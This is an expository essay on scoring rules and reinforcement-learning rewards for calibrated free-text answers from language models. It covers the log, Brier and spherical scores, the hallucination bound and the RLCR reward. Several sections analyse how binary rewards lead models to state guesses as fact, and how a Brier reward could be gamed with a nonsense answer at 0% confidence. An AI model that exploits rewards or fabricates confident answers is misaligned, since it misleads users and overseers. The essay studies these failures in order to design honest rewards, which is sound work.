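# Rewarding calibrated free-text answers when the possible answers cannot be listed

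## The problem of scoring honesty without a list of possible answers

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a number of points based on what then happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. In 1956 John McCarthy first clearly stated the property such a score needs. Economists now use scoring rules to get people to reveal what they believe, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus use them to evaluate their contributors.

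Large language models raise Brier's problem in a harder form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. A model fabricates when it states a specific answer as fact despite giving it a low probability, and a good reward would make fabrication lower the model's expected score. But the classic scoring rules assume a known list of outcomes (rain or no rain, one of six candidates), and a free-text question doesn't come with one.

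### Scoring rules for a known list

Suppose there are m possible outcomes. The forecaster reports probabilities r₁ to rₘ, which add up to 1, and then outcome i occurs. If the forecaster actually believes the probabilities are p₁ to pₘ, the expected score of a report is the average of its scores over all outcomes, weighted by p₁ to pₘ. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report, r = p, has the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. Higher scores are better here, but much of the recent literature flips the sign and uses losses.

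Three strictly proper scoring rules recur throughout the subject. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives them in the form below. The two columns on the right apply them to a forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three outcomes.

| Rule | Score when outcome i occurs | If the 0.6 outcome occurs | If the 0.1 outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log rᵢ | −0.51 | −2.30 |
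| Quadratic (Brier) | 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₘ²) | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Spherical | rᵢ / √(r₁² + … + rₘ²) | 0.88 | 0.15 |

The logarithmic score has no lower bound, and a forecaster who gave probability 0 to the outcome that occurred scores minus infinity. The quadratic and spherical scores are bounded, but computing them requires the forecast's probability for every possible outcome, including those that did not occur.

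A two-outcome case shows why honesty wins. Let r be the reported probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score then simplifies to 1 − 2(r − y)². Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number, never changes which report is best, so papers on language models usually keep only −(r − y)², the binary Brier score. If the real probability of rain is p, its expected value is

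−p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is a penalty for reporting a probability r that differs from the forecaster's belief p, and it is zero only when r = p. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of −0.21 from reporting 70%, −0.25 from reporting either 50% or 90%, and −0.30 from reporting 100%.

Many sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Honestly reporting 70% then scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and show that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. This matters because a common way of training language models amounts to using the linear score.

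### Calibration and its usual measure

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 40% of the answers it gives at 40% confidence are right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues and used as its main measure. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 30%, of which 12 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

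Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has an expected calibration error of 0 but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports expected calibration error but relies on proper scores for comparisons. On the binary Brier score, which is proper, the constant forecast averages −0.21, while a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones gets closer to the maximum of 0.

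For yes-or-no questions, all this carries over to language models fairly well. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120b on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already on record, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward in each run. On 965 further questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, 0.054 with the spherical and 0.057 with the quadratic. It fell only to 0.095 with a less familiar rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. Each rule had only one training run, so the small differences mean little, but the last result suggests that strictly proper rules can differ in how well they train calibration, even though the same report earns the best expected score under all of them.

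### What free text changes

The possible answers to an open question cannot all be listed. A language model builds text from tokens (words or pieces of words), and Shao and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. Computing the quadratic or spherical score would require summing the squared probabilities of all of them. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the true answer, and it is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property.

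Even the logarithmic score runs into trouble when one answer can be worded in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that an image in one class does not also belong to another, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. In their example, a model that has to name the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If each string counts as a separate answer, the model seems to be in real doubt, and its logarithmic score is −0.69 when the answer key has "Paris". But the first two strings belong to one answer class, meaning all the wordings that express the same answer, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its members. The class "Paris" therefore has probability 0.9, which raises the score to −0.11 although the model's knowledge of France has not changed.

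A person or a model must therefore decide which wordings count as the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model, which treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. It was right on 92.7% of hand-labelled cases from one set of questions and 95.5% from another. That is accurate enough for measuring uncertainty, but it is less clear that it is accurate enough for assigning rewards, because models tend to learn to exploit such errors during training.

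A model also normally gives only one answer, and its probabilities do not appear in the text. They can be partly recovered by repeated sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated on question answering. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A user who asks only once cannot see the model's confidence, because the answer "Paris" looks the same at 90% as at 40%.

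One could ask the model to write out its probability distribution over answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) agree that a complete distribution would sometimes be more useful, but they consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer, especially for models that reason at length before each one. In their main method, the model instead gives one answer and a number for its confidence in that answer.

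### The reward of 1 or 0

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce answers and adjusting it towards those that earned more reward. For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning relied on such binary rewards.

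The standard design gives an expression of uncertainty the same zero as a wrong answer (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025). If a right answer earns 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam without negative marking, who does better to write "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". They direct the argument mainly at benchmarks, most of which use the same scoring. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outrank the one that says "I don't know" when unsure.

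In the training method that Turtel and colleagues used, the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt counts for its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and that in eight attempts at a hard question the model says "I don't know" six times, guesses wrong once and guesses right once by luck. The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess gets +7/8 and becomes more likely. The other seven attempts get −1/8 each, so training discourages the six honest replies exactly as much as the wrong guess. If the lucky guess had also been wrong, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and the model would not have changed. Because "I don't know" never scores above the group average, this reward can make it less likely but never more likely.

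Asking the model to state its confidence as well does not help if the reward ignores it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, class the 1-or-0 reward as only weakly proper, because reporting the true confidence maximises the expected reward but so does reporting any other number. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) says the reward is not a proper scoring rule and expects it to produce an overconfident model. Which description is right depends on what counts as the report. If the report is the stated confidence, it has no effect on the reward. If the report is the distribution from which the model draws its answers, the average reward equals the probability that this distribution gives to the correct answer. This is the linear score, which a forecaster maximises in expectation by putting all the probability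 on the most likely answer.

Damani and colleagues used the 1-or-0 reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and asked for its confidence only at test time. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and gains like this are why developers use the reward. After training, the expected calibration error and the average squared error of the stated confidence were both 0.37, and the confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with 63.0% accuracy that said "100%" to every question would get the same three results. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, while the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

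### A running example

Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure engraver was born. The model gives town A a probability of 0.4, town B 0.2, and 400 other places 0.001 each. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.4 are right 40% of the time. After the model names A and B, the remainder, which is the probability that neither is correct, is 0.4. This is the same as A's probability, although none of the other places is likely enough to be worth mentioning.

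Under the 1-or-0 reward, a model that draws its answers in proportion to its beliefs earns 0.4² + 0.2² + 400 × 0.001² = 0.2004 on average, while a model that always says A earns 0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards always saying A, and asking it the same question repeatedly no longer reveals its doubt. "A", "A, but I am only 40% sure" and "certainly A" all earn the same 0.4 if the checking program reads only the place name. If the model learned that both A and B were wrong, the probability of each of the 400 other places would rise to 0.0025, and stating one at random as fact would still earn more on average than "I don't know".

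The response "A, with about 40% confidence" gives the best guess and shows how uncertain it is. "A or B" is right 60% of the time but leaves open which. "I don't know" misleads nobody but leaves out that A is 400 times as likely as any of the minor candidates. A broader answer, such as the region that contains A and many of the other places, might well be right and might be all the questioner needed. People disagree on which of these to reward, mostly because they disagree on what should be scored, and each of the five main views favors a different response.

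Scoring the model's whole distribution over text, rather than a single reply, rewards the model for assigning the probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.001 to the appropriate answers. Scoring named answers with stated probabilities favours "A, 40%", perhaps followed by "B, 20%". A reward for the decision to answer or decline makes plain "A" the best reply when errors are penalized lightly, and "I don't know" when they are penalized heavily. Rewards for set-valued answers, which name several possibilities or a broader category and count as right if they include the truth, can favour "A or B" or the region, depending on how heavily vagueness is penalized. If the score depends on what a reader would believe after reading the reply, the model can use any wording that leaves the reader about 40% confident in A and aware that the engraver may well come from somewhere nobody has mentioned.

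## Scoring the model's whole distribution over text

Before a language model writes a word about the engraver, it gives some probability to every reply it could write. This distribution includes the 0.4 for town A, the 0.2 for town B and the split of the remainder among 400 other places, which no reply of sensible length could spell out. If a strictly proper rule scores the distribution itself, the model does best by getting all these probabilities right. Training this way requires only a reference answer to each question, so nobody has to teach the model to put its confidence into words or grade its phrasing. The approach also has a longer record than its rivals, because ordinary language-model pre-training is an example of it.

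The table gives the expected scores of three distributions on the engraver question, assuming that the probabilities in the first row are correct.

| Distribution from which the model draws its answer | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on A, 0.2 on B, 0.4 spread over the others | −3.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 on A, 0.05 on B, 0.05 spread over the others | −4.24 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
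| 1 on A | −∞ | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Both proper rules put the honest distribution first and the certain one last, while the 1-or-0 reward reverses the order.

### The logarithmic score and next-token training

A scoring rule is local if it uses only the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local rule. Multiplying it by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, does not change which report is best. The theorem requires more than two possible outcomes, as Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011) note in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*.

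To derive the logarithmic score, suppose the score is f(rᵢ), a smooth function of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes outcome i has probability pᵢ maximises the expected score p₁f(r₁) + … + pₘf(rₘ), with the reports adding up to 1. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the expected score, so pᵢf′(rᵢ) is the same for every outcome. If honesty is always best, then rᵢ = pᵢ, and p·f′(p) must take the same value at any two probabilities that can appear in one forecast. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities can each appear in a forecast with the same small third probability, so p·f′(p) is constant and f is a logarithm. With two outcomes, p appears only with 1 − p, so other scores also satisfy the condition, including the binary Brier score.

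Locality makes it feasible to score free text. A language model computes the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the name of town A consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the name has probability 0.4 and its score is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92. At each step, the model only has to make the probabilities of some 50,000 tokens add up to 1. Since one of these tokens marks the end of the text, the products form a distribution over strings of every length. Pre-training maximises the sum of these logarithms over a vast collection of text, so it applies a strictly proper scoring rule to an unlimited set of outcomes without listing them.

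The logarithmic score is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Cutting the probability of the true answer from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the score as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. Critics have long objected to this sensitivity, which is one reason to try the bounded rules.

### Quadratic and spherical scores, token by token

In 2024 Shao and colleagues avoided summing squared probabilities over all strings by applying the quadratic or spherical score at each token. At each position in the reference text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the actual next token is the outcome. The sum of squares then covers only the vocabulary, and the text's score is the total over all positions.

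This total differs from the quadratic score of the whole string, which, unlike the logarithmic score, is not the sum of its tokens' scores. The total is still strictly proper. At each position, the expected score is highest only if the model's probabilities for the next token equal the true ones given the preceding text. A string's probability is the product of these token probabilities, so a model that gives some string the wrong probability must have the wrong probability for at least one of its tokens, and it loses expected score there. This does not conflict with Bernardo's theorem, because the rule also uses the probabilities of tokens that did not occur.

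However, bounded rules can penalize a model very little for leaving out unlikely answers. Suppose a model gives no probability to the 400 minor places, 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. Its expected quadratic score falls from 0.200 to 0.111, but its expected spherical score falls only from 0.4477 to 0.4472. The spherical score depends on the direction of the vector of probabilities, and 400 tiny entries barely change that direction. Shao and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to train models to keep a little probability on every token. In their example, the spherical score was 0.9010 without this small probability and 0.9011 with it. They had to add a logarithmic term for tokens whose probability fell too low.

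Their experiments covered translation and summarization. Models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with the logarithmic score on all three datasets, followed by the spherical score and then the quadratic. The other two scores helped as a second stage of training. Fine-tuning an English–German translation model with the quadratic score raised its BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.61 to 28.01, and fine-tuning with the spherical score raised it to 28.07. Replacing the logarithmic score with either one during instruction tuning of the open model LLaMA-7B added over 3 BLEU points on average across four translation tasks.

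These gains are weak evidence about honesty. The team measured the quality of translations and summaries generated by searching for highly probable strings, so the results mostly concern the model's most probable outputs. The logarithmic score dropped significantly during fine-tuning with the quadratic or spherical score. The three scores share an optimum, but a model that doesn't reach it can improve on one while getting worse on another.

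Later work has used the method without settling this. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes next-token training with any strictly proper scoring rule. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) applied the quadratic score to models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors. With equal amounts of further training, the quadratic score beat both the logarithmic score and a squared error on the vectors. They mainly measured how predictable the generated text was to a separate language model, which again gives little evidence about whether the probabilities were right.

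### Estimating a score from samples

The quadratic score of a whole answer is also within reach if an estimate will do. Draw two answers, x₁ and x₂, independently from the model, and let y be the true answer. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and compute

1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂].

Each of the first two terms equals 1 with probability P(y), the model's probability for the true answer, so together they average 2P(y). Two independent draws both give a particular answer x with probability P(x)², so the last term averages the sum of P(x)² over all answers. The expression therefore averages exactly the quadratic score, and we can evaluate it without knowing any of the model's probabilities.

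The estimate is 1 if at least one draw is right, 0 if both are wrong and differ, and −1 if both are wrong and identical. A model that always names A gets 1 on 40% of such questions and −1 on the other 60%, an average of −0.2, as in the table above. The −1 penalizes confident fabrication, in which the model gives the same wrong answer both times it is sampled.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate because its model predicts a vector representing several tokens at once and supplies no token probabilities. The paper's metric, BrierLM, applies the estimate to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four results and multiplies it by 100. BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with the usual logarithmic loss on conventional models, where both measures are available. The estimate would be useless for a full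 paragraph because two draws would almost never match each other or the reference. Grouping the draws by meaning makes matches common again, but then somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Subtracting one number from the 1-or-0 reward has a similar effect. The model draws an answer a and earns 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability rₐ that it gave to a. Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. On average it therefore moves the model along

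Σₐ (cₐ − rₐ)∇rₐ = ∇(r_y − ½ Σₐ rₐ²),

where cₐ is 1 for the true answer y and 0 for the rest, and ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The expression in brackets on the right is half the quadratic score. On the engraver question, naming A earns 0.6 when right and −0.4 when wrong, which averages 0 if A is right 40% of the time. The same holds for every other answer, so a calibrated model has nothing to gain by shifting its probabilities.

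*Narrow Decision Models* sets out this identity, and *SanSi* (2026) tested such a reward on a model that chooses among listed options. In three runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% with ordinary supervised training. Expected calibration error was lower each time, averaging 0.076 instead of 0.093. With free text, the right number to subtract is the probability of the whole answer class, which the model does not output directly.

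### Near misses and unknown totals

An exact match gives no credit for a close answer. Kernel scores replace the test of identity with a measure of similarity, and equal twice the average similarity between a draw and the true answer, minus the average similarity between two draws. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the quadratic score again. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) notes that one true answer per question is enough to compute them. The energy score works with distances between vectors:

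average of |x₁ − x₂|^α − 2 × average of |x − y|^α.

The first term rewards variety among the draws, and the second rewards closeness to the truth. The score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) used it to train image generators, and the model behind BrierLM was also trained with it, using eight draws at each step.

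The choice of similarity measure matters because two distributions get the same score if the measure doesn't distinguish between them. Jiang and colleagues construct an example with token vectors in which two forecasts have the same average vector, and hence the same squared error, although their quadratic scores are 0.46 and −0.14. On the engraver question, a measure that treats A and B as very similar would hardly penalise a model for confusing them.

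Dawid and colleagues address models that give each text a weight but whose total weight can't be computed, so the weights can't be converted into probabilities. Their rules compare the observed outcome only with chosen neighbours and use only ratios of weights, so the unknown total cancels. For text, the neighbours could be all strings that differ from the observed one in a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token answer has about 500,000 neighbours, a manageable number compared with the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Such a rule doesn't assess how the model divides probability between strings that no chain of neighbours connects, such as short and long answers. *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2011) develops the counterpart for continuous quantities. Standard language models don't need either kind of rule, because their token probabilities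 already add up to 1.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

For models that reason before answering, reinforcement learning can base the reward on the probability of the reference answer. The model writes its reasoning, then the trainer replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to it after that reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this probability as the reward, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses its logarithm.

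Only the logarithm is proper. The probability is the linear score, which has the same average as the 1-or-0 reward. Suppose answer i is true with probability pᵢ and the model gives it probability rᵢ. As rᵢ increases, the average reward rises at a rate of pᵢ under the probability reward and pᵢ/rᵢ under the logarithm, consistent with the weights of 1 and 1/p in *RL2ML* (2026). When the model is calibrated, the logarithm's rates all equal 1, so the model gains nothing by moving probability from one answer to another. Under the probability reward, the rate is still 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so training keeps increasing A's probability.

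*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the two by a series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the first term. The other terms matter most when p is small, so the usual reward approximates the logarithm fairly well on questions the model nearly always gets right, but poorly on obscure facts.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answer, so lower is better.

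| Reward | Correct, taking the likeliest token each time | Correct, sampling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

All three models are about equally good at picking the likeliest answer. The first two give that answer nearly every time they are sampled, and when they are wrong, they assign the reference answer a very low probability. The model trained on the log-probability spreads its probability over more answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a probability reward differs little between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it 0, whereas a log-probability reward differs greatly. They did not measure calibration error, and perplexity favors a model trained on almost the same quantity. Still, the pattern matches the theory, and it recurred with the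 other model and a second set of problems.

The probability reward fails on long answers because their probabilities are too small to learn from. At a perplexity of 3, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the separate tokens, partly because the likelihood of the whole sequence was too sensitive to synonyms, but this average is still a linear score at each token and therefore improper. In the experiments with Llama on mathematical proofs, the plain probability reward left perplexity unchanged at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but so did ordinary supervised training, and the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. The log-probability reward thus let the model learn from long answers, but the experiments did not show that its reasoning helped.

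The logarithmic reward also applies to each chain of reasoning separately. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and half of the model's chains end with certainty in one and half with certainty in the other. Averaged over many chains, the model's probabilities are calibrated, but its expected score is minus infinity because half the chains give the correct answer zero probability. The reward encourages calibration in the distribution after each chain, so the model should still give both answers equal probability when it finishes reasoning.

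### A perfectly calibrated sampler still fabricates

Suppose all this works and the model has exactly the right probabilities. Every reply it draws about the engraver still states some place as fact, and in 40% of cases the model gives that place a probability of 0.001. It is right half as often as a model that always says A. Further training with a strictly proper rule will not help, since the distribution is already the best possible.

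The score also penalizes any probability the model puts on "I don't know", because the reference answers are all names of places. If the model moves half of each place's probability to "I don't know", the logarithmic score falls by 0.69 whichever place is right.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a general result of this kind. It concerns arbitrary facts, which a learner cannot infer from other facts. Their example is a post about who had what for lunch, where, when and why. They make the setting as favourable as they can:

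- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each contains at most one claim, and all the claims are true.
- False claims of the same type vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, all claims that were absent from the data are equally likely to be true, and equally frequent on average. (A weaker version lets them differ by a limited factor.)

The model then writes documents without a prompt, and any false claim counts as a hallucination. Calibration here means that the claims which the model writes with probability z have an average frequency of z in real documents. Under these assumptions, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

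hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and the monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once among them, divided by n.

The monofact rate appears in the bound because of a statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate. If half of the posts so far describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of the next posts will describe a new lunch. A calibrated model must give unseen lunches roughly the total probability they have in real documents, so about half of its own posts will describe lunches absent from its training data. Nearly all of these posts will be false, because the model cannot tell the few real unseen lunches from the far more numerous false ones. With a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.5, no miscalibration and a million false claims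 for every true one, the bound is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

The theorem covers less than its title suggests. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or invented book titles, since most real titles appear many times in the training data. Real documents also contain several related facts, which might lower the hallucination rate. The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a model can hallucinate less by being less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately reduced calibration by shifting probability towards well-learned facts, and hallucination fell. Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable, and point out that developers already reduce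 it after pre-training, with some loss of calibration.

### Choosing the reply by another rule

The natural reply to the objection is that a model can have a calibrated distribution without sampling its answers from it. The theorem limits only text sampled directly from the distribution. A developer can use the distribution for its probabilities and choose the words by a different rule.

Even crude rules improve accuracy. Always giving the likeliest answer raises it from 20% to 40% on the engraver question, and in the MATH experiment it raised the accuracy of the model that had learned from log-probabilities from 34.7% to 43.3%. Another rule is to draw two answers and reply only if they match, drawing a new pair if they don't. Shao and colleagues use this procedure in their 2025 paper to make a model's output less random when its probabilities are unavailable. It selects each answer in proportion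 to the square of its probability. On the engraver question, it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the combined share of the 400 minor places falls from 40% to 0.2%. Accuracy rises to 36%, and each reply takes about ten draws.

Neither rule gives the reader a calibrated statement, because a reply of just "A" still does not show the model's doubt. A program could measure that doubt from the distribution, but the reward for the distribution does not encourage the model to express it in the reply. Kalai and Vempala left open how to turn a calibrated predictor into a model that writes factual text. Kalai and other colleagues later looked for part of the answer in how tests score "I don't know".

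Training the reply separately is also difficult, because the same parameters usually produce both the distribution and the reply. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the base models' calibration. A developer who wants to rely on the distribution must therefore either consult an unmodified copy of the base model or reward the new model for stating its probabilities correctly.

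## Scoring the answers named, each with a stated probability

If a model states its confidence in its reply, a grader can score that number directly, without access to the distribution behind it. On the engraver question, the reply becomes "town A, 40%". The grader then marks A right or wrong, and with only two outcomes, the classic scoring rules apply again. But unlike a weather forecaster, the model chooses what its probability refers to, and this creates a loophole.

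### A nonsense answer at 0%

Let q be the stated confidence, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The binary Brier score is −(q − c)². An honest answer of "A, 40%" scores −0.36 when A is right and −0.16 when A is wrong, an average of −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with no confidence, such as "the Moon, 0%", scores 0, the highest possible score.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, a model that honestly reports p scores −p(1 − p) on average. A nonsense answer reported with probability 0 scores 0, which is better than the average for any answer that is less than certain. The score is still proper for whichever answer the model names, but it does not reward the model for naming a good one.

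Participants at one meetup who scored their answers to open questions this way also noticed that someone 50% sure of an answer does better by writing gibberish with a probability near 0. Their fix was to add points for right answers and subtract points for wrong ones, in proportion to the stated probability. If q is the stated probability and p is the chance that the answer is right, that rule gives an average score proportional to q(2p − 1), so the best report is 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below (worked out here). Another suggestion was to keep separate scores for calibration and for the number of right answers. This is sensible for a quiz, where people can look at both, but reinforcement learning needs a single number.

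### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

One way to close the loophole is to treat the answer as fixed text and train the model only on its stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model write its answer and then its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They clip q to between 0.001 and 0.999 because a wrong answer at full confidence would otherwise get a reward of minus infinity.

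This is the logarithmic score for two outcomes, so the model earns the most on average by stating its honest confidence. A nonsense answer with 0% confidence would still earn more than any honest guess, but the model cannot learn to give such answers because the training never changes the answer.

With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86 (0.5 is guesswork). A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error, at 0.019, but its AUROC was only 0.82.

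The skill carried over unevenly to other questions. On medical exam questions the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training, while on commonsense questions it stayed at about 0.29. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have many right answers, and had it give a confidence for each answer it listed. The calibration error fell from 0.532 to 0.082.

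With this design, the reward cannot improve the answers. A developer who also wants better answers has to train twice, or find a reward that can safely train both the answers and their stated probabilities.

### A bonus for being right

Damani and colleagues add the correctness reward to the Brier score. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average is

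p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model loses (q − p)² by misstating its confidence, and an honest report earns p². Honest "A, 40%" therefore earns 0.16 and honest "B, 20%" earns 0.04, while nonsense at 0% still earns 0 and has become the worst honest reply. The theorem that Damani and colleagues prove has two parts, and both follow from this formula:

- For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.
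- Among answers with honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The table compares the average rewards on the engraver question. The last column replaces the squared error with the logarithmic score.

| Reply | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A, 40%" | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.273 |
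| "B, 20%" | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.300 |
| "A, 100%" | −0.60 | −0.20 | −∞ |
| Nonsense, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, an answer stated as certain scores 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that it is correct. This is negative when the answer is more likely wrong than right, and naming one of the 400 minor places as certain would score −0.998. If a refusal counts as an answer at 0%, the model's best guess with an honest probability scores higher on average than either the same guess stated as certain or a bare "I don't know".

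Squaring p gives a model less reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected 1-or-0 reward but only 0.02 to this one. This is probably why forecasting models trained on this score alone explored hard questions less, a result reported in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025).

### Why the logarithm fails here

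With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest answer is p minus the entropy of a two-way bet, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For A this is 0.4 − 0.673 = −0.273, which is less than the 0 earned by a nonsense answer given probability 0. An honest answer beats nonsense only if its probability exceeds about 65% (worked out here). Below 27%, a less likely answer earns more than a more likely one.

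When the stated confidence q is low, a scoring rule penalizes a right answer more than a wrong one. Damani and colleagues give the general condition that the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as this difference. For the squared error, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithm, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1%, 6.9 at 0.1%, and has no upper limit. A bonus of 1.7 would make it worthwhile to name A, but with any fixed bonus, some unlikely answers would still score worse than nonsense.

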